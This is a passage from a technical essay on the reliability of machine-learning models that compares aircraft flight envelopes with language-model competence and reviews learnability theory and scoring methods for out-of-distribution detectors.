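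Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 networks that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images. These scored 86.2 percent on ImageNet, and pairs of them classified 6 percent of ordinary images differently, compared with 25 percent of ObjectNet images.

Engineers can't derive a model's scope from its design and training data the way they can calculate much of a flight envelope from an aircraft's shape and strength. They have to test the finished model, and test it again whenever they retrain it. One advantage over aircraft is that every copy of a finished model has exactly the same parameters, so what engineers learn about one copy applies to all of them, provided the copies are run in the same way.

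### Is there a safe middle?

An envelope with an irregular edge could still be useful if its middle were safe. Pilots can rely on an undamaged aircraft at moderate speed and 1 g, even if they don't know exactly where it would stall. For language models, the equivalent would be a range of easy tasks that they never get wrong.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a range in 32 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers used people's judgements to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

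Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, but the models still made errors on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family answered even 60 percent of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

The models also gave little sign of where their limits were. The share of questions they declined to answer seldom rose with difficulty, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. In the paper's example, a user sees a model add 50-digit numbers, then finds that it fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the same sum is written with a plus sign.

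These results are dated, because the models were old even by 2025 and the study left out systems that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common such failures are.

Some apparent failures on easy tasks come from faults in the questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed or corrected faulty questions in samples from fifteen popular tests, most of which researchers regarded as solved. In most of these tests, bad questions or wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' supposed errors. Real errors remained, though, and on most of the cleaned tests none of the leading models of January 2025 scored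 100 percent. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the cleaned tests have 200 questions each, and a model that is wrong 1.5 percent of the time would still get all 200 right about once in twenty attempts.

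More recent models still make mistakes on tasks that test designers call easy. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning in Bangla, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced correct plans for 96 percent of easy problems and 69 percent of hard ones. Some abilities are closer to perfect. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised impossible requests in 100 percent of easy cases and 99 percent of hard ones. These tasks differ too much from the 2024 ones to measure progress since GPT-4, but with a 4 percent error rate, the easy planning problems are not a safe region like the middle of an aircraft's flight envelope.

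*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes the errors of current systems as often "local" and "opaque", because a model can answer one question correctly and then fail on another that looks almost the same.

Language models' own judgments of difficulty may not reliably show which tasks are safe to give them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of questions from a graduate economics exam on a scale from 1 to 10. The models could pick out the very hardest questions, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to whether they answered correctly. Adding a red herring hurt their performance most on the questions they had rated as easy.

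### Better coordinates

A learned system's failures can look scattered because people are describing its inputs badly. Similarly, an aircraft's stalls would look erratic to someone who recorded its speed but not its load, and recording both would reveal the pattern.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, found a similar pattern in small neural networks that learned an artificial game. On each turn the network sees four masses, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total mass in the first slot matters. A high total (24 or more) switches a hidden mode on, a low total (12 or less) switches it off, and a neutral total (anything in between) leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the chances of each kind of total on the next turn, which depend on the mode.

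The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their predictions were about as far off as if they had stored the wrong mode. There are only 24,435 possible sets of totals, so Tsiokos could check all of them. The ones the networks got wrong were concentrated near the two cutoffs between low, neutral and high, a pattern that would not have been obvious without adding up the individual masses. A few failures remained even when the networks received the exact totals, so this does not explain all of them. It is unknown whether large systems behave the same way.

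The quantities that matter for a language model are harder to list than those for an aircraft. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes 18 of them. Each is a scale that starts at 0 and measures how much a task demands of whoever attempts it. Some cover abilities such as logical reasoning, others cover knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. Written instructions define each level.

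GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, and its ratings agreed well with those of a group of people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted success rate against level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

One small reasoning model had ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0, and the model got 90.5 percent of that test right. It got 13.3 percent right on a set of olympiad problems that require levels of around 4 and sometimes 5.

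For each model, the researchers trained a separate program that estimates the model's chance of success on a single question without running the model first. Its inputs are the 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

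| Questions used to test the predictions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting success from the model's average score alone would give an AUROC of 0.5. A language model trained to predict success from the full text of each question matched the ratings on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks it fell much more than the ratings' AUROC did.

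Nineteen numbers that people can understand predict success on new tasks better than a program that reads every word, which is good evidence that competence has some order. Some of the errors that Vendrow and colleagues found also followed a pattern. When they asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85 percent of the time.

The predictions are weaker on new benchmarks, where people would most want them. An earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues (2025) reports that the AUROC fell on these benchmarks by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers suggest that the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few very hard ones. If so, broader data should help, but the program that predicts competence also has trouble with unfamiliar material.

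An ability level is also very different from a load limit. An airliner with a limit of 2.5 g can safely pull 2.4 g, but a model with an ability of 4 fails half the time on tasks at level 4. Suppose its success rate follows the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve and is 90 percent at level 2. Its success rate would be only 98.8 percent at level 0, where the task makes no demand at all on that scale, so the model would not be right 99 percent of the time at any level. A steeper curve could reach 99 percent at levels above 0, and some of the measured curves are much steeper than others.

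Eighteen scales are not many more than the five variables that the A350's computers limit, and a program can rate a task before anyone relies on the answer. But the ratings come from another language model instead of a physical instrument. The curves are also fitted to each model's past results, so developers have to measure every new model separately. All 15 models in the study date from before March 2025. The scales apply only to tasks written in words. For a runway detector, engineers would first have to identify which properties of an image, such as glare or worn paint, make the runway hard to find.

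## When can a detector learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

If nobody can specify in advance which inputs a model will handle competently, engineers might settle for a detector, a program that rejects inputs unlike the training data. They would normally have to build it from the training data alone, because they can't collect examples of everything a camera might record. Theorists have worked out a good deal about when this is possible.

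### The task in symbols

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an algorithm that receives n labelled examples from the training distribution and produces a detector, h. For each new input, the detector either gives one of the known labels or rejects the input as unfamiliar. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from a second distribution, whose inputs have none of the known labels. The algorithm isn't given α or any examples from this second distribution.

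The risk of a detector is the average cost of its mistakes. If every mistake costs 1, the risk is simply the share of inputs that the detector gets wrong:

R(h) = (1 − α) Rᵢₙ(h) + α Rₒᵤₜ(h)

Here Rᵢₙ(h) is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects or mislabels, and Rₒᵤₜ(h) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. Suppose a detector rejects or mislabels 5 percent of familiar inputs and accepts 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, its risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075.

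The designers choose a class of detectors, H, such as all those that a neural network of a certain size can represent. They also need a list, usually infinite, of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the algorithm has to cope with. Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm A such that, for every pair on the list,

E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

S is the training sample, E is the average over all samples of size n, and inf R(h) is the lowest risk that detectors in H can reach or approach. In words, with enough data the algorithm does about as well as the best detector in H, and the same amount of data is enough for every pair.

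This standard is relative, so an algorithm can meet it and still produce a bad detector if every detector in H is bad. When there are no unfamiliar inputs, the definition reduces to the usual one for learning from labelled examples, where an algorithm can often succeed whatever the distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed on every distribution once unfamiliar inputs appear.

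### When the two kinds of input overlap

Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. A number below 0.5 must be familiar and a number above 1 must be unfamiliar, but a number in between could be either. If the two kinds are equally common, half of all inputs fall in this middle region, and any detector gets half of those wrong. The lowest possible risk is therefore 0.25.

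Fang and colleagues show that learning requires what they call the linear condition. For every α,

inf R(h) = (1 − α) inf Rᵢₙ(h) + α inf Rₒᵤₜ(h)

The right-hand side allows a different detector for each term. In the example, a detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side must use the same detector for both terms, and at equal shares it is 0.25.

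The condition matters because the training data contain no information about α, so the algorithm can't adapt to it. If α is 0.2, accepting the whole middle region gives a risk of 0.1 and rejecting it gives 0.4. If α is 0.8, the two risks are reversed. Accepting half of the region gives a risk of 0.25 in both cases, which is 0.15 more than the best detector for each. Any other compromise has a higher risk in one of the two cases, and more training data can't reduce the 0.15 excess.

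The linear condition is necessary and sufficient for a single pair of distributions with unknown α, and it is still necessary for longer lists. If H contains at least two detectors that accept different inputs, no algorithm can succeed on a list of all possible pairs, because many of those pairs overlap.

*GradPCA* (2025) has a related theorem about finished detectors. For any detector and any training distribution, there is some unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. This is because the unfamiliar inputs could all lie in the region that the detector accepts. The detector would then get every one of them wrong, so even if it got every familiar input right, it would be correct only half the time when the two kinds of input are equally common.

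Some overlap can arise by accident. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) points out that a finite sample can always miss a label that its source produces. If one in 10,000 photographs from a source shows a donkey, a training set of 30,000 has about a 5 percent chance of containing no donkeys. A classifier trained on a set without donkeys would have no label for them, although they come from the training distribution.

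### When they don't overlap

It is often reasonable to assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. No photograph of a cat is also a photograph of a teapot, for instance. The two distributions then have disjoint supports, where the support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be impossible in this case. Their theorem depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, which measures how flexible H is.

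H shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of splitting the set into accepted and rejected inputs, H contains a detector that makes that split. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, if H consists of all the detectors that each accept a single interval of numbers, its VC dimension is 2. An interval can contain both of two numbers, either one alone, or neither, but any interval that contains the smallest and largest of three numbers also contains the middle one.

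In ordinary learning with two labels, a task is learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite, as it normally is for a neural network of fixed size. But for detectors, a finite VC dimension is an obstacle. If a set of detectors H has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and includes detectors that accept unlimited numbers of inputs, then detection is not learnable for the list of all non-overlapping pairs.

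To see what goes wrong, suppose half of the familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the other half between 2 and 3, while the unfamiliar ones lie between 1.2 and 1.8. A detector that accepts two intervals would be perfect. One that accepts a single interval can cover everything from 0 to 3, for a risk of α, or only one of the familiar groups, for a risk of (1 − α)/2. The first option is better when α is below one third and the second when α is above it, but again the algorithm isn't given α. A larger class H would solve this example, but as long as its VC dimension is finite, some other pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions will be too complicated for it.

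The problem remains when detectors are measured by AUROC, which does not depend on α. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for rankings. Detection is not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the equivalent of the VC dimension for a class of rankings. For d = 100, that is only about 20,400 inputs.

### Are digital images a way out?

Detection can be learnable for all non-overlapping pairs if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues show that, for a single familiar class and under mild assumptions, it is learnable for all such pairs exactly when H contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. With three possible inputs, there are eight ways to accept or reject them, and H must include the seven that accept at least one input.

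One algorithm that then works accepts exactly the inputs in the training set. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and with enough data the training set will contain nearly all the familiar ones.

Digital images are finite in number, so the theorem applies to them. A 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images, a figure with more than 362,000 digits. But a detector needs one bit of storage for each possible input to be able to represent every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. There are about 563 trillion possible black-and-white images of 7 by 7 pixels. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has only 16 trillion bits, so it couldn't represent every division of even these images.

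The amount of data required is just as unrealistic. A camera almost never takes exactly the same photograph twice, so an algorithm that accepts only its training images would reject nearly every new one. Fang and colleagues also prove that a large enough network can succeed on any finite set of inputs, and they regard this as theoretical support for several popular detectors. The support is weak for photographs, because the network would have to be far larger than any that people could build.

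### Shorter lists

Shortening the list of distributions can also make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues consider lists with finitely many training distributions, each of which may be paired with many unfamiliar ones. If the inputs are bounded, detection is then learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each training distribution and any small margin, H must contain a detector whose error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs are each within that margin of their lowest possible values. The same detector must meet this standard for every unfamiliar distribution paired with that training distribution.

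Suppose the familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and all the unfamiliar ones lie above 1.2. A detector that accepts everything up to 1.1 satisfies the condition. If the list also includes an unfamiliar distribution between 0.5 and 1.5, no detector can satisfy it.

Under this condition, the algorithm only has to identify which training distribution on the list produced its sample and return the detector suited to that distribution. The excess risk falls almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to roughly a tenth.

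Fang and colleagues argue that this case is practical because researchers only have finitely many datasets. This seems to overstate its practicality, because infinitely many distributions could have produced the one dataset an engineer has. The theorem would help someone who knew that the images came from one of three cameras and had already described the output of each camera.

They also prove that detection is learnable when inputs fill a known region fairly evenly, provided H has a finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector for each pair. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs together must cover the whole region, and neither kind may be concentrated in a tiny part of it. A suitable algorithm picks the detector that accepts all the training examples but as little of the region as possible. This works because any part of the region without familiar inputs must contain unfamiliar ones,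 so a lack of training examples in one part is evidence that inputs there are unfamiliar.

*Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) describes a related approach in which the algorithm also receives samples from a reference distribution over all inputs. These samples help identify the regions where inputs are common. Engineers could probably obtain similar samples by recording unlabelled images while a system is in use.

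### Accepting only what must be familiar

Detectors often do reasonably well on standard tests, which seems at odds with the many negative theorems. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) try to narrow this gap between theory and practice. They let detectors accept any set of inputs, so a rigid class H can no longer cause failure, and they relax the requirement on the amount of data.

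Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any target accuracy and confidence, one fixed number of examples is enough for every pair on the list. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always reaches the target and stops, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the unknown distributions. Engineers could plan how much data to collect in the uniform case, but in the non-uniform case they would have to keep collecting until the algorithm stopped, without knowing beforehand how long that would take.

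Garov and Chaudhuri assume that α is known, but show that knowing it makes no difference when a perfect detector exists for every pair. Knowing α can matter when there is overlap. In the first example above, an algorithm designed for that one pair and given that α is 0.2 could accept everything from 0 to 1. This is the best choice, but it is still wrong for 10 percent of inputs.

The paper's main algorithm, the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure, finds every pair of distributions on the list whose familiar part could have produced the training sample. It rejects any input that the unfamiliar part of any of these pairs could produce, and accepts the rest. If the true pair is on the list, the detector never accepts an unfamiliar input. It may reject familiar ones, though, and the question is whether these errors disappear as the sample grows.

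The answer depends on what engineers can assume about the distributions.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes if the familiar inputs fit within a known diameter, otherwise not in general |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes if the familiar inputs fit within a known diameter, otherwise not in general |
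| No overlap, and the familiar support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, and the familiar support is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known diameter |

### Gaps too small to notice

The result in the first row of the table is stronger than the earlier impossibility theorem because it holds for any detector, even with unlimited data. The proof uses familiar inputs that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, except perhaps for a tiny gap somewhere. If there is a gap, all the unfamiliar inputs are at a single point inside it.

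Even if there is no gap in the familiar inputs, there is a 90 percent chance that none of 100 examples will fall in a particular interval of width 0.001. The sample then looks the same whether or not that interval is a gap. More data would reveal a gap of this width, but there could always be a narrower one.

To be safe, the detector must be unlikely to accept any particular point, since that point might be unfamiliar. But then it must reject much of the interval, and if there is no gap, all of those rejections are mistakes. Garov and Chaudhuri calculate that no algorithm can guarantee an average risk below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, this limit is 0.09, only slightly below the risk of 0.1 from accepting everything.

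The same argument disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension and a condition much like compatibility are together enough. In the counterexample, each detector accepts the whole interval from 0 to 1 except for one point. The VC dimension is 1, because any single point is rejected by some detector but no detector rejects two. For each possible position of the unfamiliar point, one of these detectors is perfect, but a learner can't tell which from the training data.

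Garov and Chaudhuri also define a VC dimension for the list of pairs itself. The list shatters a set of inputs if it contains a matching pair for every way of splitting the set into familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the list shatters sets of any size, and probability can shift freely within the supports, detection is not uniformly learnable.

Suppose there are 3N possible inputs, of which N, chosen at random, are unfamiliar and the other 2N are familiar. After N examples, at least 2N inputs remain unseen, and the detector cannot tell from the sample which of these are unfamiliar. If it accepts all the unseen inputs, its risk is α, the share of test inputs that are unfamiliar. If it rejects them all, its risk is at least (1 − α)/2. Accepting some and rejecting others does no better than the smaller of these two figures. When α is less than a third, the smaller figure is α, so no algorithm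 with a fixed number of examples can guarantee to beat a detector that accepts everything.

### Distance, smoothness and shape

The simplest positive result assumes that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example. If τ is 0.3 and the examples are 2 and 2.5, it accepts everything from 1.7 to 2.8.

This works well in a few dimensions, but the number of examples used in the proof grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the familiar inputs fit within a diameter of 10τ, and the engineers want a risk of at most 0.05 with 95 percent probability. By the proof's formula, about 155,000 examples are enough in two dimensions and 7 trillion in six. Real data may need far fewer, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. Still, examples in many dimensions tend to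 be so far apart that the detector would reject nearly every familiar input unless τ is large.

Fang and colleagues had already shown that detection is learnable with such a gap if the inputs are bounded. Handwritten digits are their example of data far from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different labels, is near it. They leave the theory of such near cases open.

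Garov and Chaudhuri's results on smooth densities are a partial answer. They assume that the density f of one of the two distributions satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ

for known constants C and γ, which means that it can't change abruptly. Suppose the unfamiliar inputs have such a density. It must be zero at every familiar input, because there is no overlap, so it stays low nearby. In one dimension with C = γ = 1, at most one unfamiliar input in 10,000 lies within 0.01 of any given training example. The detector can therefore accept a small region around each example at little risk.

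If the density of familiar inputs is smooth, those inputs must become rarer before the unfamiliar region begins, and the detector accepts only regions where training examples are common. This gradual decline is rather like the buffeting that builds up before an aircraft stalls, and engineers can set the limit before the unfamiliar region begins.

The result concerns distributions that fade to zero within a limited region. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that most standard distributions are smooth enough, including the bell curve, but a bell curve can produce any number, so unfamiliar inputs would always overlap with it.

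A support is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It then contains the convex hull of the training examples, so a detector can safely accept everything in the hull. This works very well when inputs are single numbers, where 1,000 examples leave out, on average, only about one new familiar input in 500. In two dimensions it can fail completely. If nearly all the familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, a hull with finitely many corners misses almost all of them.

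Requiring the familiar distribution to have a density rules out this example, because the edge then has zero probability. With enough examples, the hull will cover nearly all the familiar inputs. But those inputs can be concentrated arbitrarily close to the edge, so no single number of examples is enough for every distribution. Even for points spread evenly through a ball, the hull can need trillions of examples. A case marked "learnable" in the table can therefore still require too much data to be practical.

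### Knowing the shape in advance

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, learning from positive examples only. Leslie Valiant, who founded the modern theory of learning, used elephants to explain its appeal: "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the same problem when there is only one familiar class.

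H is a class of possible shapes for the familiar region. A standard algorithm accepts only the inputs that lie in every shape in H that contains all the examples. If the detector may accept any set of inputs, the problem is uniformly learnable exactly when the class of all finite intersections of shapes in H has finite VC dimension.

The runway detector's approach cone, with its six ranges, is a six-dimensional box. The intersection of two boxes is another box, and the algorithm takes the smallest box that contains all the examples. About 6,600 examples are enough for this box to cover 99 percent of familiar inputs with 95 percent probability. This is because a thin layer can be marked off inside each of the true box's 12 faces so that each layer contains one familiar input in 1,200. If every layer contains an example, the learned box misses at most the inputs in these layers, which are no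 more than 1 percent of familiar inputs. The chance that a given layer contains no examples is about 0.4 percent, so the chance that any of the 12 does is less than 5 percent. Knowing that the region is a box reduces the number of examples needed from trillions to thousands.

Detection is not learnable for some simple classes. If each shape is everything on one side of a straight line in the plane, the class has a VC dimension of only 3. But intersections of these shapes include polygons with any number of sides, so the class of intersections has infinite VC dimension, and detection is not learnable.

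Engineers might also want the detector to be one of the shapes in H, perhaps so that inspectors can verify it more easily. Ben-David and colleagues show that this requirement changes which classes are learnable. Suppose the familiar set is {1}, {2}, or {1, 2, i} for some larger number i, and the sample contains only 1s and 2s, with plenty of each. The safe answer, {1, 2}, isn't in the class. The algorithm can instead output {1, 2, i}, with i picked at random from a thousand numbers, so it accepts any particular unfamiliar number with a chance of at most one in a thousand. In general, an algorithm of this kind exists exactly when H has a finite VC dimension and always allows a random choice that is unlikely to accept any particular unfamiliar input.

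Some classes can be learned only by an algorithm that makes random choices. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that an algorithm can learn it without random choices. This does not affect digital images, because the paper gives conditions that settle the question for any class on a finite or countable set of inputs. The result also means that no measure resembling the VC dimension can settle the question in every case.

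### Which assumptions can engineers check?

Engineers can make sure that inputs are bounded. If every number in a 224 by 224 colour image lies between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 388 units apart. Engineers can also test whether a support is convex. The support of raw photographs isn't, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure, which a camera doesn't normally produce. The ranges of an approach cone form a convex support by design, but people have already written that boundary down.

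Assumptions about unfamiliar inputs are much harder to check. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar image 3 units from a training image knows that τ must be less than 3, but no number of such measurements can rule out another unfamiliar image that is closer. A finite sample also cannot confirm that a density is smooth, because the density may have a gap too narrow to show up in the sample. Adding random noise to every input would make the densities smoother, but it would also spread the two supports and could make them overlap.

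It may not always matter where an input came from. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a classifier usually gives the same answer to two identical inputs, whichever distributions produced them. An unfamiliar input may also be easy to classify if it lies among many training examples and far from the boundary between labels. They suggest measures of risk that take this into account. They also suggest studying detectors that receive a whole batch of unlabelled inputs at once, and studying average cases instead of the worst case. Real unfamiliar inputs seldom come from an opponent who has studied the detector, so the worst case may well be too pessimistic for ordinary use.

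Examples of inputs from outside the envelope would help a detector most. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which an algorithm must learn to recognise a language model's false statements. Learning this from correct statements alone is as hard as working out which of many possible languages a list of sentences comes from, which is famously difficult. If the algorithm also has labelled examples of false statements, it can always learn eventually, although there is no fixed limit on how long that takes.

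Fang and colleagues likewise note that detectors do much better when their training includes some unfamiliar inputs, but they leave this out of their theory because such inputs may not be available. Engineers can collect only a small part of the unfamiliar inputs a system could meet. A model's own mistakes are easier to collect because engineers find them in ordinary tests.

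## What do detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure?

Engineers build novelty detectors to recognise unfamiliar inputs, although no algorithm can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. A typical detector computes a single score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The easiest scores to obtain come from a classifier that engineers have already trained for a different task, choosing among its own labels.

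### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its answer, called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* for catching both wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs. They also warned that the number is misleading on its own.

The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps some information that confidence throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

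E = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

where f₁ to f_K are the raw scores for the K labels. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so the detector rejects an input if its energy is too high. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives these raw scores to two images:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4, 2, 1 | 1, −1, −2 |
| Sum of exponentials | 64.7 | 3.2 |
| Confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
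| Energy | −4.17 | −1.17 |

All three scores for the second image are 3 lower than those for the first. This raises the energy by 3 but leaves the confidence unchanged, because confidence depends only on the differences between scores. A detector with an energy threshold of −2 would accept the first image and reject the second, but no confidence threshold could separate them. The logarithm of the confidence is the energy plus the highest raw score. For the first image, this is −4.17 + 4 = −0.17.

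Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network's confidence was 1.0 for one of these photographs and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. For a wider comparison, the researchers set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95 percent of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted, called the miss rate here. Random guessing would give a miss rate of 95 percent. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, the miss rate averaged 51 percent with confidence and 33 percent with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 with confidence to 0.92 with energy, and it fell on two of the six sets.

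Familiar images often have low energy, but the usual training procedure doesn't require them to. It rewards a network only for its softmax shares, so adding 3 to every raw score for an image changes its energy without changing the reward. This leaves a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training distribution.

One plausible reason is that familiar images contain more of what the network has learned to detect. Each raw score is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, which may respond to patterns such as fur or wheels. An object without familiar patterns tends to produce low sums. According to *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), existing methods for spotting new kinds of object rely on this absence of familiar features. If so, a detector may reject a cat half hidden behind a tree, and may accept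 a photograph of a cat beside an animal the network has no label for, because the visible cat keeps the scores high.

### Distances and boxes

Other detectors look at the features directly. To use the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training images through the network, record the features z of each image, and calculate the average μ_c for each class c. They also calculate the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class:

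d² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the class average by 3 in only the first feature has a distance of 1.5. The same difference in only the second feature gives a distance of 6, which is much more unusual.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that checks whether a new image's features fall within ranges seen in training. For each class, the method clusters the features of the training images that the network labels correctly, then draws a box around each cluster from the smallest to the largest value of every feature. In the paper's small example, the four images of one class have features (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52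 for the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network gives this label to a new image with features (0.45, 0.50), the monitor accepts the label. If the features are (0.20, 0.40), it rejects the label, even if they lie in another class's box.

Such a monitor is fast and easy to inspect, and it never rejects an example that engineers used to build it. It can, however, reject new images of the same class. By the same calculation as for pixels, a box built from 1,000 images with 512 independent features would contain 36 percent of new images of that class. Real features are related to one another, which raises the percentage. Engineers can also enlarge the boxes, but larger boxes let in more unfamiliar images. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box may still represent something new.

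### What a classifier has no reason to learn

All these scores depend on the features the classifier learned to tell its own labels apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider this a basic flaw. A classifier of cats and dogs only needs to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, not those that set an aeroplane apart from both. If an aeroplane shares some of the features that count towards "cat", the classifier may confidently label it a cat.

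Li and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 that better formulas can't fix the detectors. Distance in feature space measures whether the network's internal state is unusual, and confidence measures whether one label fits much better than the others. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

One clear demonstration uses a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which labelled 95 percent of images from those classes correctly. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled obvious dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

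A network with only two or three labels can classify inputs using very few features, so these examples may exaggerate the problem. Li and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. One of their sets of unfamiliar images came from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), a collection of 31,807 images of 637 kinds of thing that have no ImageNet label. The appearance of things the model has no label for is called semantic shift. The images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet, which limits covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the right answers unchanged. The other sets were close-ups of textures, and plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection.

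Li and colleagues first tested how well the features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the best case. They trained a linear classifier on features from both kinds of image, labeled by their true source, and tested it on held-out images. Even with these labels, which ordinary novelty detectors don't have, the classifier could not clearly separate the harder sets. This is good evidence that some of the information is missing from the features or hard to extract. It does not show that the remaining error is irreducible, as Li and colleagues claim, because a classifier with curved boundaries might do better, and the Mahalanobis distance itself produces curved boundaries.

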